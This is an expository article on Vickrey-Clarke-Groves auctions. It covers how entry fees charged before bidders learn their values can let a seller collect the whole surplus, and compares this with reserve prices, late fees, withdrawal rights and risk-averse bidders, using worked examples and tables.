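# Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions with entry and information fees: efficient allocation and what the seller can collect

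## Auctions, what bidders know and when, and the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

In an auction, the buyers' bids determine who gets the goods and what each buyer pays. Auction theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how an auction's rules affect bidding, and therefore the allocation and the seller's revenue. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, every bidder does best by reporting honestly what the goods are worth to her, so the seller can give them to whoever values them most. With one good for sale, this is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

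The auction that allocates a good most efficiently does not always earn the seller the most revenue. In a second-price auction, the winner pays what her strongest rival would have paid and keeps the difference between that price and what the good is worth to her. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) derived the auction with the highest expected revenue and found that it sometimes leaves the good unsold even when a bidder would pay more for it than it is worth to the seller. Myerson assumed that bidders know their values when they decide whether to take part. If the seller can charge them before they learn their values, the conflict between revenue and efficient allocation may ease or disappear.

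### Values, payoffs and the three moments of knowledge

Myerson uses a painting to illustrate two reasons a seller may not know what a bidder would pay. The bidder may enjoy the picture more or less than other people do, or she may have information about whether it is an old master or a copy. In the first case, hearing what a rival would pay gives her no reason to revise her own value. In the second case it does, since a low figure suggests the rival has evidence that the picture is a copy. The theory below assumes values of the first kind, called private values. It also assumes that bidders' values are statistically independent and that everybody knows the probability distributions from which they are drawn.

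Payoffs are linear in money. A bidder who pays p gains v − p if she wins a good worth v to her, and −p if she wins nothing. She is risk neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average gain, and she can pay whatever she owes. Under these assumptions, a payment moves money from bidder to seller without changing the total gain of the bidders and the seller. This total, called the surplus, is the winner's value minus any costs of entry or learning. The examples here assume that the seller has no use for the good, so the seller's share of the surplus is the revenue.

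Economists assess a bidder's welfare at three stages. Ex ante, she does not yet know her own value. At the interim stage, she knows her own value but only the distribution of the others'. Ex post, everybody's value is known. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which they evaluate welfare and in whether they account for people's incentives to misreport. One of the simpler concepts is ex post efficiency, which means that the good goes to the bidder with the highest value, given what bidders have learned.

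Two constraints limit what the seller can do. An auction is incentive compatible if no bidder gains by misreporting what she knows. It satisfies the participation constraint if a bidder expects at least as much from taking part as from staying out, where she pays nothing and gets nothing. Myerson imposes the participation constraint at the interim stage, after a bidder learns her own value, and for every possible value, so even a bidder who finds the good nearly worthless must not expect a loss. An ex ante constraint, which applies before she learns her value, is weaker because it requires only that her gain be non-negative on average over the values she might have.

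By Myerson's revelation principle, the seller cannot get round these constraints with a more elaborate game of bids, rounds and side payments. For any auction and the strategies bidders use in it, the seller could instead ask each bidder for her value, work out the bid she would have made, and apply the original auction's rules to those bids. If a bidder could gain by lying about her value here, she could also have gained in the original auction by bidding as though her value were different, so her original strategy would not have been her best. It is therefore enough to study auctions in which bidders report their values and have no reason to lie.

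### How the VCG rule works

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey proposed that sellers take sealed bids, award the good to the highest bidder and charge her the second-highest bid. If the top bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. Bidding below her value changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid lies between her bid and her value, and then she loses a good she could have bought at a profit. Bidding above her value changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid lies between her value and her bid, and then she wins at a loss. Vickrey noted that this also saves bidders effort, because each needs to work out only what the good is worth to her and need not study her rivals.

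The general rule covers any number of goods, including goods that bidders want in packages. It combines Vickrey's auction with later work by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each bidder i reports a value for every bundle she might receive, and the seller chooses the allocation a with the highest total reported value. Write W for that total, and S₋ᵢ(a) for the part of it that belongs to everybody except i. Write W₋ᵢ for the highest total the others could have reached had i been absent. Bidder i then pays

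pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − S₋ᵢ(a),

which is the loss her presence causes the others. For one good the formula gives back the second-price auction: without the winner, the runner-up would have had the good, and with her the others get nothing, so she pays the runner-up's value. The losers displace nobody and pay nothing.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under this rule, meaning that it is best whatever the others report. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a proof of a few lines. Fix the reports of the others, truthful or not, and let vᵢ(a) be what allocation a is really worth to bidder i. Her gain is

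vᵢ(a) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(a) + S₋ᵢ(a)] − W₋ᵢ.

The seller computes W₋ᵢ without the bidder, so her report affects her gain only through the allocation a. She wants the a that makes the bracket as large as possible. The seller picks a to maximise the bidder's reported value plus the others' reported values. If she reports the truth, that sum is the bracket itself, so the seller picks an allocation that maximises her gain, and no other report can do better.

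When every bidder is truthful, the bracket equals W, so bidder i ends up with W − W₋ᵢ, the amount by which total surplus would shrink if she stayed away. This contribution is never negative, so no bidder regrets taking part, even ex post. It is also her information rent, the gain she keeps because the seller does not know what she knows. The seller gets what remains of W after every bidder has taken her contribution, which can be nothing when there are several goods.

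*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) opens with such a case. In 2016–17 the US Federal Communications Commission sold broadcast spectrum to mobile carriers. One stage fixed how many frequency blocks each carrier won, and a later stage used the VCG rule to decide which blocks each would get. In an area of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a combined $12.2 million for the blocks they received in the later stage, and neither paid anything. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* reports three zero-revenue outcomes in all from that stage. These bids and payments concerned only the choice among blocks, so the zero payments do not mean that the carriers got their spectrum free.

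Competition does not always prevent this. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder would pay $2 billion for a pair of licences but nothing for just one, while two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The two small bidders win. If either were absent, the remaining bidders could get at most $2 billion in value, which the other small bidder already gets. Neither winner causes the others a loss, so neither pays. If the large bidder would instead pay $1 billion for each licence separately, the same calculation gives a price of $1 billion per licence. This problem does not arise when a single good is sold, because the price is always the second-highest value, though the winner still keeps the difference between that value and her own.

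### The charge the rule leaves open

The proof relies only on the fact that W₋ᵢ, in the expression for bidder i's gain, does not depend on her report. Truthful reporting therefore remains a dominant strategy if we replace W₋ᵢ with any other amount hᵢ that is independent of her report, whether a constant or a quantity computed from the other bidders' reports.

A free term of this kind appears in *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973). Groves considered a firm whose head must coordinate several divisions, while only the division managers know their own conditions. A manager who keeps only her division's profit may send false information to sway the head's decision. Groves has the head also pay her what the head expects the other divisions to earn, minus a constant Aᵢ. Her interests then match the head's, whatever the constant is. Groves suggests reading Aᵢ as a fixed charge on the division each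 period, "say, a 'franchise' price".

In an auction, the seller can add a fixed charge Fᵢ to the VCG payment without changing how anyone bids. This is almost the only way to collect more. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, under mild conditions on the possible values, the VCG rule is the only one that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, always allocates efficiently and involves no payments by or to losing bidders. A seller who wants more revenue while keeping the first two properties must give up the third and charge bidders who may win nothing. Whether they will agree to pay depends on the participation constraint.

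### Two bidders with values between 0 and 1

Suppose two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from [0,1], and the seller has no use for the good. Vickrey shows that the second-highest of N such values averages (N − 1)/(N + 1). The highest averages N/(N + 1). With two bidders, the second-price auction therefore yields an average surplus of 2/3 and average revenue of 1/3. The bidders keep the remaining 1/3, or 1/6 each.

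A bidder's expected surplus is 1/6 ex ante, before she learns her value. At the interim stage, when she knows her value v, she wins with probability v and pays v/2 on average when she wins, so her expected surplus is v²/2. This ranges from 0 for a bidder with value 0 to 1/2 for a bidder with the highest possible value, 1. Ex post, the winner's surplus is the difference between the two values, and the loser's is 0.

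If the seller sets a reserve price of 1/2, the good cannot sell for less. With probability 1/4, both values are below 1/2 and there is no sale. With probability 1/2, exactly one value is above 1/2, and that bidder pays 1/2. With probability 1/4, both values are above 1/2, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

| | No reserve price | Reserve price of 1/2 |
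|---|---|---|
| Expected surplus | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Expected revenue | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Expected rent of each bidder | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Probability of no sale | 0 | 1/4 |

The reserve price lowers the two bidders' combined surplus by 1/6. Half of that goes to the seller, and the other half is the value lost when the good stays unsold. Truthful bidding remains dominant because the reserve price acts like one more bid, placed by the seller, so the only inefficiency is in the allocation.

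Making the winner pay her own bid would not by itself raise the seller's average revenue. Vickrey finds that in the uniform case each of N bidders then offers the fraction (N − 1)/N of her value, which is half with two bidders. The bidder with the higher value still wins, and she pays half of 2/3 on average, which is again 1/3. Adding a third bidder would raise the average revenue of a second-price auction without a reserve price to 1/2, more than the reserve price achieves with two bidders.

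### Why a revenue-maximising seller accepts the waste

Myerson's explanation starts from the incentive to under-report. A bidder with a high value can always behave as if her value were lower, and the seller must leave her enough to make this unattractive. How much is enough depends on how often lower values win. Incentive compatibility forces the expected gain of a bidder with value v to equal the gain of the lowest-value bidder plus the probability of winning, added up over all values from the lowest to v. (In the example the probability of winning at value s is s, and adding up from 0 to v gives the v²/2 found above.) So each time the seller agrees to serve some value v more often, every bidder with a value above v gains. If F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v and f(v) is the density at v, then a share 1 − F(v) of possible bidders lies above v, against a density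 of f(v) at v itself. What a sale to value v really brings the seller is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

This is the virtual value φ(v), the bidder's value minus the information rent that the seller must leave to bidders with higher values to serve her. In lecture slides, Shah calls a distribution regular when φ never falls as v rises, as with uniform, exponential and Gaussian values. When all bidders share one regular distribution, Myerson's optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price at which φ equals the good's value to the seller. For values uniform on [0,1], φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2. Selling to a bidder with value 0.3 brings in at most 0.3 but gives up 0.7 in rents to bidders with higher values, so the seller does better to refuse the sale.

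A reserve price raises revenue by making bidders with high values pay more. A bidder with the highest possible value wins with or without a reserve price, but the reserve raises her expected payment from 1/2 to 5/8 because she can no longer buy the good cheaply when her rival is weak. Myerson gives an extreme example with a single bidder whose value is uniform between 0 and 100. If the seller will always sell, the bidder reports a value near zero and pays almost nothing. If the seller refuses any offer under 50, the seller earns 25 on average but loses half of all possible sales.

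With n bidders, the same reserve of 50 remains optimal, but it does less harm as n grows because the good stays unsold only with probability (1/2)ⁿ. A second kind of waste can appear when bidders' values have different distributions, because the good may go to the bidder who values it less. If one value is uniform on [0,1] and the other on [0,2], the virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2, and a first bidder with value 0.8 beats a second with value 1.2. Myerson's seller handicaps the bidder who might have a very high value, to discourage her from understating it. The seller must know the distributions to do this. A seller who misjudges F will choose the wrong reserve price, although bidders will still have no reason to lie. The VCG rule doesn't require the seller to know the distributions.

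If bidders already know their values, no auction that always sells to the highest bidder can raise more than 1/3 on average. Myerson proves that expected revenue depends only on who gets the good in each case and on how much the lowest-value bidders expect to gain. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, extend this result beyond single goods, showing that a generalised VCG rule earns the most revenue of all efficient mechanisms. In the two-bidder example, the lowest-value bidder expects to gain nothing, so even a small fixed charge would make her stay out. A bidder who has yet to learn her value would weigh the same charge against an average gain of 1/6.

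## Charging for entry before bidders know their values

A bidder who does not yet know what the good is worth to her has no private information, so the seller need not leave her an information rent. Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, illustrate this with two buyers who do not know their values and a seller who decides whether they can learn them, much as the owner of an oil field can decide which tests buyers may carry out. The seller charges both buyers an entry fee, lets them learn their values, and then holds a second-price auction with no reserve price. If each fee equals the buyer's expected profit from the auction, the seller gets the entire surplus.

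### How the fee collects the whole surplus

The sale has four steps:

1. The seller announces a VCG auction with no reserve price and a fee Fᵢ for each bidder i.
2. Each bidder, not yet knowing her value, pays the fee or stays out.
3. The bidders who paid learn their values.
4. They bid, and the seller allocates the good and charges the winner by the VCG rule.

The right fee follows from working backwards. In the last step bidder i gains her contribution to the surplus, W − W₋ᵢ. When she decides whether to pay, she knows only the average of this gain. The most she will pay is therefore

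Fᵢ = E[W] − E[W₋ᵢ],

where E stands for the expected value. Moreno and Wooders (2011), in *Auctions with heterogeneous entry costs*, prove that for one good and bidders with the same distribution, this holds in any standard auction that always sells to the highest bidder. A seller who preferred to make the winner pay her own bid would charge the same fee.

With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], expected surplus is 2/3 with both and 1/2 with only one, so each pays an entry fee of 1/6. The auction still brings in 1/3 on average, and the two fees add another 1/3, raising expected revenue to 2/3.

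For n such bidders, the fee is n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1)), or 1/2 for one bidder, 1/6 for two and 1/12 for three. The fees total 1/(n + 1), so they matter most when competition is weak. In Myerson's example of a single bidder with a value between 0 and 100, the seller can charge a fee of 50 and then let the bidder take the good for free. This earns twice as much as the best price, and the good is always sold.

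No other arrangement earns more, because revenue is the surplus minus what the bidders gain. The VCG rule maximizes the surplus, and bidders who expected a loss would stay out. With entry fees, a reserve price would reduce the seller's revenue. If the reserve is 1/2, each of the two bidders expects to gain only 1/12 from the auction and will pay at most that to enter. Total revenue is then 5/12 from the auction plus 1/6 from entry fees, or 7/12, compared with 2/3 without a reserve.

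The fee does not change the bids, because a bidder who has paid it cannot get it back by bidding differently. Suppose she has paid 1/6, learns that her value is 0.3, and faces a rival bid of 0.25. Her payoff is 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.167 = −0.117 if she wins and −0.167 if she loses. Either way she would have done better not to enter, but winning still leaves her 0.05 better off than losing, as it would without the fee.

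### Unequal bidders and several goods

Bidders with different prospects must pay different fees. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and a stronger bidder's is uniform on [0,2]. Expected surplus is 13/12 with both bidders, 1 with only the stronger bidder and 1/2 with only the weaker one. The stronger bidder's fee is therefore 7/12 and the weaker bidder's is 1/12. The auction brings in another 5/12, so the seller expects to collect 13/12 in total.

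Oi (1971), in *A Disneyland Dilemma*, analysed the problem of a seller who must charge everyone the same entry fee. His example is an amusement park that uses a two-part tariff, charging for admission and again for each ride. If all visitors are alike, the park earns most by pricing a ride at what one more ride costs to provide and setting admission equal to a visitor's whole gain from the rides. If visitors differ, the ideal tariff keeps the same ride price but charges each visitor her own admission fee, which Oi thought hard to implement and probably illegal. With a single fee, the park must either charge no more than the smallest gain any visitor gets from the rides or lose the visitors whose gain is below the fee.

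The seller faces the same choice with the two unequal bidders. A common fee of 1/12 keeps both in and yields revenue of 7/12. A common fee of 1 keeps out the weaker bidder, and the stronger one pays it because she then faces no rival and gets the good at a price of zero. Revenue rises to 1, but the good goes to the stronger bidder even in the quarter of cases where the weaker one values it more.

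The formula also applies to auctions of several goods, including those where VCG payments are zero. In Ausubel and Milgrom's licence example, each of the two small bidders pays nothing but adds $2 billion to the surplus. A seller who could foresee these values would charge each of them a $2 billion entry fee and collect the full $4 billion.

But each small bidder would agree only if she expected the other to take part. Alone, she could not raise the total value above the $2 billion that the large bidder offers for the pair, so she would pay the fee and gain nothing. This problem does not arise with a single good, because a bidder gains more when a rival stays away.

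### What the argument assumes

Full extraction by this route rests on five premises:

1. The seller knows the distributions of the bidders' values, because the fee is an average over them.
2. No bidder has private information about her own value when she pays.
3. Bidders are risk neutral and have the money, since they pay for a gamble whose average gain, after the fee, is zero.
4. A bidder who has learned her value cannot withdraw and recover the fee, as she would like to whenever v²/2 is less than 1/6, that is, when her value is below about 0.58.
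5. The seller keeps to the announced rules and does not, for example, add a reserve price once the fees are in.

Eső and Szentes note that the simple scheme works only when buyers start with no private information. We can easily test this premise in the example by keeping the fee the same and changing only when buyers pay it.

### The same fee charged late

Suppose the bidders already know their values when the seller asks for the fee. A bidder with a value near zero rarely wins, so she will not pay the fee. Let v* be the lowest value at which a bidder pays it. A bidder with this value wins only if her rival has stayed out, which happens with probability v*, and she then pays nothing for the good. Her expected gain before the fee is v* × v*, which must equal the fee e, so v* = √e.

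The general condition appears in Hernando-Veciana, in *On the Sub-Optimality of Entry Fees in Auctions with Entry*. For N bidders and a reserve price r it is

e = (v* − r) F(v*)^(N−1),

where F(v*) is the probability that a given rival's value is below the cutoff.

A late fee of 1/6 therefore keeps out every bidder whose value is below 0.408. If everybody entered regardless, a bidder with value v would expect to gain v²/2 before the fee, so only bidders with values above 0.577 would find it worthwhile to pay 1/6. But because bidders with low values stay out, an entrant sometimes faces no competition, which makes entry worthwhile for bidders with values between 0.408 and 0.577 as well.

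Each bidder pays the fee with probability 0.592, so fees bring in 0.197 on average. Both bidders enter with probability 0.350. The winner then pays the lower of their two values, which averages 0.605, and this adds 0.212 to expected revenue. The total is 0.409, compared with 0.667 when the same fee is charged before the bidders know their values.

The seller can choose a better late fee than 1/6. Moreno and Wooders give a formula for revenue at any cutoff, which for two uniform bidders reduces to

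1/3 + v*² − (4/3)v*³.

This is highest at v* = 1/2, which calls for a fee of 1/4 and yields 5/12.

| Fee for each bidder | Expected surplus | Expected revenue | Expected rent of each bidder | Probability of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 1/6, before values are known | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6, after values are known | 0.621 | 0.409 | 0.106 | 0.167 |
| 1/4, after values are known | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

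The late fee of 1/4 gives the same allocation and expected revenue as a reserve price of 1/2. In both cases only bidders with values above 1/2 compete, the highest of them wins, and a bidder with value 0 gains nothing, so expected revenue is equal by Myerson's result. Only the form of the payments differs. Under the reserve price, a lone bidder pays 1/2 and losers pay nothing, while under the fee every entrant pays 1/4, including losers, and a lone bidder pays nothing more.

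Moreno and Wooders treat reserve prices and fees charged after bidders learn their values as two ways to set the lowest value at which bidding is worthwhile. They use "admission fee" only for a payment made before bidders learn their values, which Hernando-Veciana calls an "inspection fee." Many papers call both kinds of fee an entry fee, although only the early kind lets the seller collect the entire surplus.

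Oi's amusement park helps to explain the difference. Bidders with the same distribution of values are identical customers before they learn their values. The seller can take each one's entire expected gain with a single fee and needs to know only the average gain. Once bidders know their values, they are unequal customers and the smallest gain among them is zero, so any fee drives some of them away.

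The late fee is awkward even as a substitute for a reserve price, because the seller must know how many rivals the bidders expect to meet. When bidders' values are uniformly distributed, the best reserve is 1/2 for any number of bidders, but the best late fee with N bidders is (1/2)ᴺ, or 1/4 with two bidders and 1/8 with three. Hernando-Veciana shows that if bidders hold different beliefs about the number of rivals, no single fee induces all of them to enter at the right values. The fee also gives bidders a reason to find out how many rivals they face, since they can then judge whether it is worth paying. The early fee has the same problem, because a bidder who expects one rival will pay at most 1/6 and a bidder who expects two will pay at most 1/12.

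Fees charged after bidders learn their values are more useful when there are many goods. Relative to its size, a bidder's total gain from many independent goods is easier to predict than her gain from one, so a fee can come close to that total without excluding most bidders. *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples* (2017) describes a VCG auction in which each bidder may pay a fee for the right to buy any item at the highest rival bid. The fee equals her median gain, given the others' bids. If each bidder values a set of items at the sum of her values for the individual items, the better of this auction and selling the items separately earns at least one eighth of the highest possible revenue. This guarantee is far weaker than full extraction, but it holds even though bidders already know their values.

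Refusals cause a further problem in *Simultaneous Auctions are Approximately Revenue-Optimal for Subadditive Bidders* (2023), which adds late fees to separate auctions held at the same time. A bidder who will refuse the fee has no reason to care what she bids, and her refusal can reduce what the auctions themselves earn. The paper therefore charges the fee only at random, so that every bidder has a reason to keep her bids.

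### When the seller misjudges the distribution

A seller who charges for entry before bidders learn their values can still set the wrong fee. Suppose the seller believes that both values are uniform on [0,1] and charges 1/6, but the bidders know that the true upper limit is not 1.

If the true limit is 1.2, the right fee is 0.2, so the seller has undercharged each bidder by 1/30. Both bidders still enter, and the good still goes to the one who values it more. The seller collects 0.733 instead of 0.8, and the bidders keep the difference.

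If the true limit is 0.8, the right fee is 0.133, and two bidders who both paid 1/6 would both expect to lose money. One of them might enter while the other stays out. The entrant then pays 1/6, faces no rival and gets a good worth 0.4 to her on average. The seller collects only the 0.167 entry fee.

In the other possible outcome, each bidder enters with probability 7/8. This makes the other bidder indifferent between paying the fee and staying out, because her expected gain from a small chance of bidding alone and a large chance of competing equals the fee. Moreno and Wooders study similar entry decisions for bidders who use up resources to take part, and a fee affects the decision in the same way. Neither bidder gains anything on average, so the seller still collects the whole surplus, but the surplus falls to 0.496 because sometimes the better bidder, or both bidders, stay away.

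| True upper limit of values | Revenue with the right fee | Revenue with a fee of 1/6 | Revenue with a reserve price of 1/2 and no fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.496 or 0.167 | 0.319 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| 1.2 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.493 |

A seller who uses a reserve price loses less from the same mistakes. The best reserve would earn 0.333 when the limit is 0.8 and 0.5 when it is 1.2, so misjudging the distribution costs that seller less than 0.02 in either case. The wrong fee still earns more than the wrong reserve unless overcharging leaves a single entrant. If there is only one potential bidder, overcharging is worse still, because she stays out and the seller gets nothing. A seller who is unsure of the distribution and cannot predict how bidders will respond if the fee is too high therefore has a reason to set it somewhat low.

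How a seller learns the distribution depends on the market. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues observe in *Learning in repeated auctions* (2021) that in wine and art auctions it often comes from experts, while internet platforms can estimate it from very many past bids. Estimating it from past bids works well if each bidder appears only once or twice. But advertising auctions attract the same few large buyers repeatedly, which gives them a reason to bid below their values so that the seller will underestimate those values in later auctions. They would have the same reason to underbid if the seller set entry fees from past bids, even though the second-price rule makes truthful bidding best in any single auction.

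### Where the idea came from

Economists developed the idea of selling future gains in work on regulated monopolies before they applied it to auctions. Eső and Szentes trace the idea to *Why Regulate Utilities?* by Demsetz (1968) and a proposal by Loeb and Magat (1979), both about industries where one firm can serve the whole market at the lowest cost. Oi's tariff, published between the two, combines a price that leads people to the efficient choice with a lump sum that takes away what they gain from it, as the auction scheme does.

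Loeb and Magat's plan, in *Decentralized method for utility regulation*, lets the utility set its own price. The regulator pays it a subsidy equal to the consumers' surplus, so the firm's profit includes everything its customers gain. The firm then maximizes its profit by keeping its costs down and setting its price equal to the cost of producing one more unit. To recover the subsidy, the regulator can make firms bid for the franchise beforehand or impose a lump-sum tax. In Groves's scheme, the head office similarly pays a manager what the other divisions earn and takes back a fixed charge.

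The scheme is attractive only if the regulator gets most of the money back. Sharkey, in a comment on *Decentralized method for utility regulation*, thought the subsidy alone wholly unworkable, but saw considerable merit in combining it with franchise bidding or a tax, provided the excess profit left to the utility was small. Similarly, if an auction's entry fee is well below the bidders' expected gains, the allocation stays efficient but the seller gives most of the benefit away.

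In *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, Baron and Besanko (1984) study a regulator who commits to a policy for several periods, during which the firm's costs may change in ways that only the firm observes. The best policy depends on how much the firm's present information reveals about its later costs. If it reveals nothing, a contract signed at the start can be efficient in the second period and still give the regulator the whole surplus from that period. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain that this is possible because the firm has no real informational advantage about later periods when it signs.

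At the opposite extreme, the firm learns everything at the outset. Laffont and Tirole note that the regulator can then do no better than repeat the best one-period contract, which corresponds to charging the auction fee after bidders know their values. Between these extremes, Besanko (1985), in *Multiple period Contracts between Principal and Agent with Adverse Selection*, found that when private information is positively correlated over time, inefficiency continues beyond the first period but declines. A bidder who has a rough idea of her value before she pays is in a similar intermediate position.

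Hernando-Veciana credits Engelbrecht-Wiggans (1993) with pointing out that an entry fee can extract the full surplus. The two-buyer example in Eső and Szentes is the basis of an unpublished paper by Gershkov (2002), *Optimal Auctions and Endogenous Information Structure*. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) studies two-stage auctions, which charge fees first and then apply the VCG rule, for bidders who must spend resources to learn their values. It proves that any auction of this kind that maximises revenue is also ex ante efficient, meaning that learning and allocation together produce the largest possible surplus net of costs.

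## Bidders who can withdraw, dislike risk or lack cash

A bidder who pays the entry fee of 1/6 breaks even on average but usually loses money. With two values drawn uniformly from [0,1], she profits only if her value exceeds her rival's by more than 1/6, which happens with probability 25/72. She loses the auction and the whole fee with probability 36/72, and wins by too little to recover the fee with probability 11/72, so she loses money with probability 47/72, or about 65%. Her gains, which can reach 5/6, offset these losses.

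A bidder may want her fee back, dislike the risk of paying it, or lack the cash to pay it. She must also trust the seller to keep to the announced rules once she has paid.

### The right to withdraw

Suppose a bidder can reclaim the fee after she learns her value but before she bids. She then faces the same decision as with a late fee, which the seller charges only once she knows her value, so revenue falls from 0.667 to 0.409. Changing the fee helps very little, because Myerson's interim participation constraint now applies and revenue cannot exceed 5/12 (about 0.417).

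If a bidder can also reclaim the fee after the result, every loser does, and only the winner pays it. Each bidder then bids 1/6 less than her value, those with values below 1/6 stay out, and the fee works like a reserve price of 1/6. The seller can still earn 5/12 by replacing the fee with a reserve price of 1/2, because no bidder regrets taking part in an auction with a reserve price.

| When a bidder can reclaim a fee of 1/6 | Expected revenue | Highest revenue under any rules |
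|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| After learning her value | 0.409 | 0.417 |
| After the result | 0.355 | 0.417 |

Some lies are too risky for bidders who refuse any chance of a loss, which might seem to make these bidders easier to exploit. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with two units and one buyer, who values each unit at between 5 and 7. If she reports a value below 6, she gets both units for 10. If she reports 6 or more, she gets one unit and pays either 6 or nothing, with equal probability. An ordinary buyer with a value of 5 would report 6, because she would gain 2 on average by lying and nothing by telling the truth. A buyer who cannot risk a loss tells the truth, because if she lied she might pay 6 for a unit worth 5 to her.

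A seller facing such buyers can therefore use auctions that would not work with ordinary buyers, and the revelation principle fails. But Berzack and colleagues prove that none of these auctions earns more than Myerson's, as long as the restriction on buyers binds those with high values no more tightly than those with low values and puts no fixed cap on spending. The restriction can still help a seller who wants to leave buyers as much as possible.

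A European directive of 2011 gives consumers who buy online or by mail order two weeks to withdraw and get a full refund. *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2015) studies what a seller can do under such a rule. In its model, a buyer pays F for the option to buy the good at a price R once she knows her value. If her value equals R, she gains nothing by buying, so any positive F leaves her with a loss and she withdraws. The seller therefore cannot charge for the option.

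Their buyer starts with private information about how much she is likely to want the good. Without the withdrawal right, the seller would offer her a choice of contracts, and more optimistic buyers would pay a larger F for a lower R. With the right, a single posted price is best for the seller under certain conditions on the distributions. Krähmer and Strausz prove this by taking any set of contracts and keeping only the lowest price that covers the seller's cost, with no upfront payment in either direction. A buyer who had chosen a higher price must have been paid to do so. Removing that choice increases total surplus but reduces the buyer's part of it, so the seller gains.

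The seller's best price is the one a shop would set for customers who had already inspected the good. The law thus puts online buyers in the same position as shoppers, which was one of its aims, but it does not always make them better off. In the two-bidder auction, where neither bidder starts with private information, a withdrawal right costs the seller 1/4. Each bidder gains 1/12, and the remaining 1/12 is lost because the good sometimes stays unsold. Krähmer and Strausz show that when buyers do start with private information, they too can lose. They would have kept some rent without the right, and the seller may respond to the right by setting a price that excludes more of them.

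A right to a partial refund limits the seller less. For one buyer with a value uniform on [0,1], the best posted price is 1/2, which leaves her an expected gain of 1/8. If the law lets the seller keep a deposit of up to 1/8, the seller charges the deposit and leaves the price at 1/2. Krähmer and Strausz prove that a single contract of this form remains optimal for any deposit smaller than what the least optimistic buyer expects to gain at the posted price. If the deposit exceeds 1/8 in the uniform case, the seller must lower the price so that the buyer will still pay the deposit, and the lower price improves the allocation.

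| Largest deposit the seller can keep | Price of the good | Expected revenue | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.293 | 0.457 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The directive allows sellers to make buyers pay the cost of returning goods. This discourages withdrawal much as a deposit does, except that the seller doesn't receive the money. If returns are expensive, the seller may prefer not to ship to buyers who are likely to send the good back.

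With other distributions, a single price is not always best. *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints* (Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub, 2020) establishes exactly when it is. When it is not, and there are two types of buyer, the seller offers the more optimistic type the good for certain and the less optimistic type only a chance of getting it. An earlier version of the paper works through exponentially distributed values, where a single price is best if the two types' average values are close together and this lottery is best if they are far apart. The paper's main application is online display advertising, where publishers often cannot charge upfront fees and collect money only when a transaction takes place, but can still profit from what buyers know early on.

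*Information Design and Sequential Screening with Ex Post Participation Constraint* (Heumann, 2019) studies a seller who also controls how the buyer learns her type. Buyer and seller start out equally informed, and the buyer can still opt out at the end. The seller earns the most by letting her learn gradually, so that at each moment she knows only a lower bound on her type.

Even where the law doesn't require refunds, a seller might offer them. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows that nonrefundable prices are optimal if the consumers who expect to value a good most also tend to be proportionally the least certain of its value. When bidders start with no private information, as in the two-bidder auction, refunds can only reduce the seller's revenue.

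### Bidders who dislike risk

A risk-averse bidder prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Her utility function flattens as her gain x rises, for example −exp(−2x), where x is measured in units of the highest possible value. The most she will pay to enter is c, the sure amount she likes as much as taking part in the auction without an entry fee.

In the two-bidder auction, she gains nothing with probability 1/2, and otherwise gains some amount d between 0 and 1 with density 1 − d. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives

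exp(−2c) = 1/2 + ∫₀¹ (1 − d) exp(−2d) dd = 0.784,

so c is about 0.122. A risk-neutral bidder would pay 0.167.

Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy for a risk-averse bidder, because for any given rival bid she compares two certain outcomes, and her attitude to risk does not affect which is larger. The good therefore still goes to the bidder who values it most. The seller collects 0.244 in fees and 0.333 in the auction, or 0.577 of the 0.667 surplus. The bidders keep 0.045 each on average, but this only compensates them for the risk and leaves them no better off than if they had stayed out. With the more cautious utility function −exp(−5x), each bidder pays a fee of at most 0.083 and the seller's total falls to about 0.5, still above the 5/12 she would earn with a reserve price.

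The seller can recover part of the loss by making the winner pay her own bid. Among risk-neutral bidders this would not change average revenue, but risk-averse bidders pay something to avoid uncertainty. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value v who wins pays a price she cannot predict. In a first-price auction she knows the price, and with the utility function −exp(−2x) she bids the sure amount that she finds as costly as that uncertain price:

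b(v) = ½ ln[(exp(2v) − 1)/(2v)].

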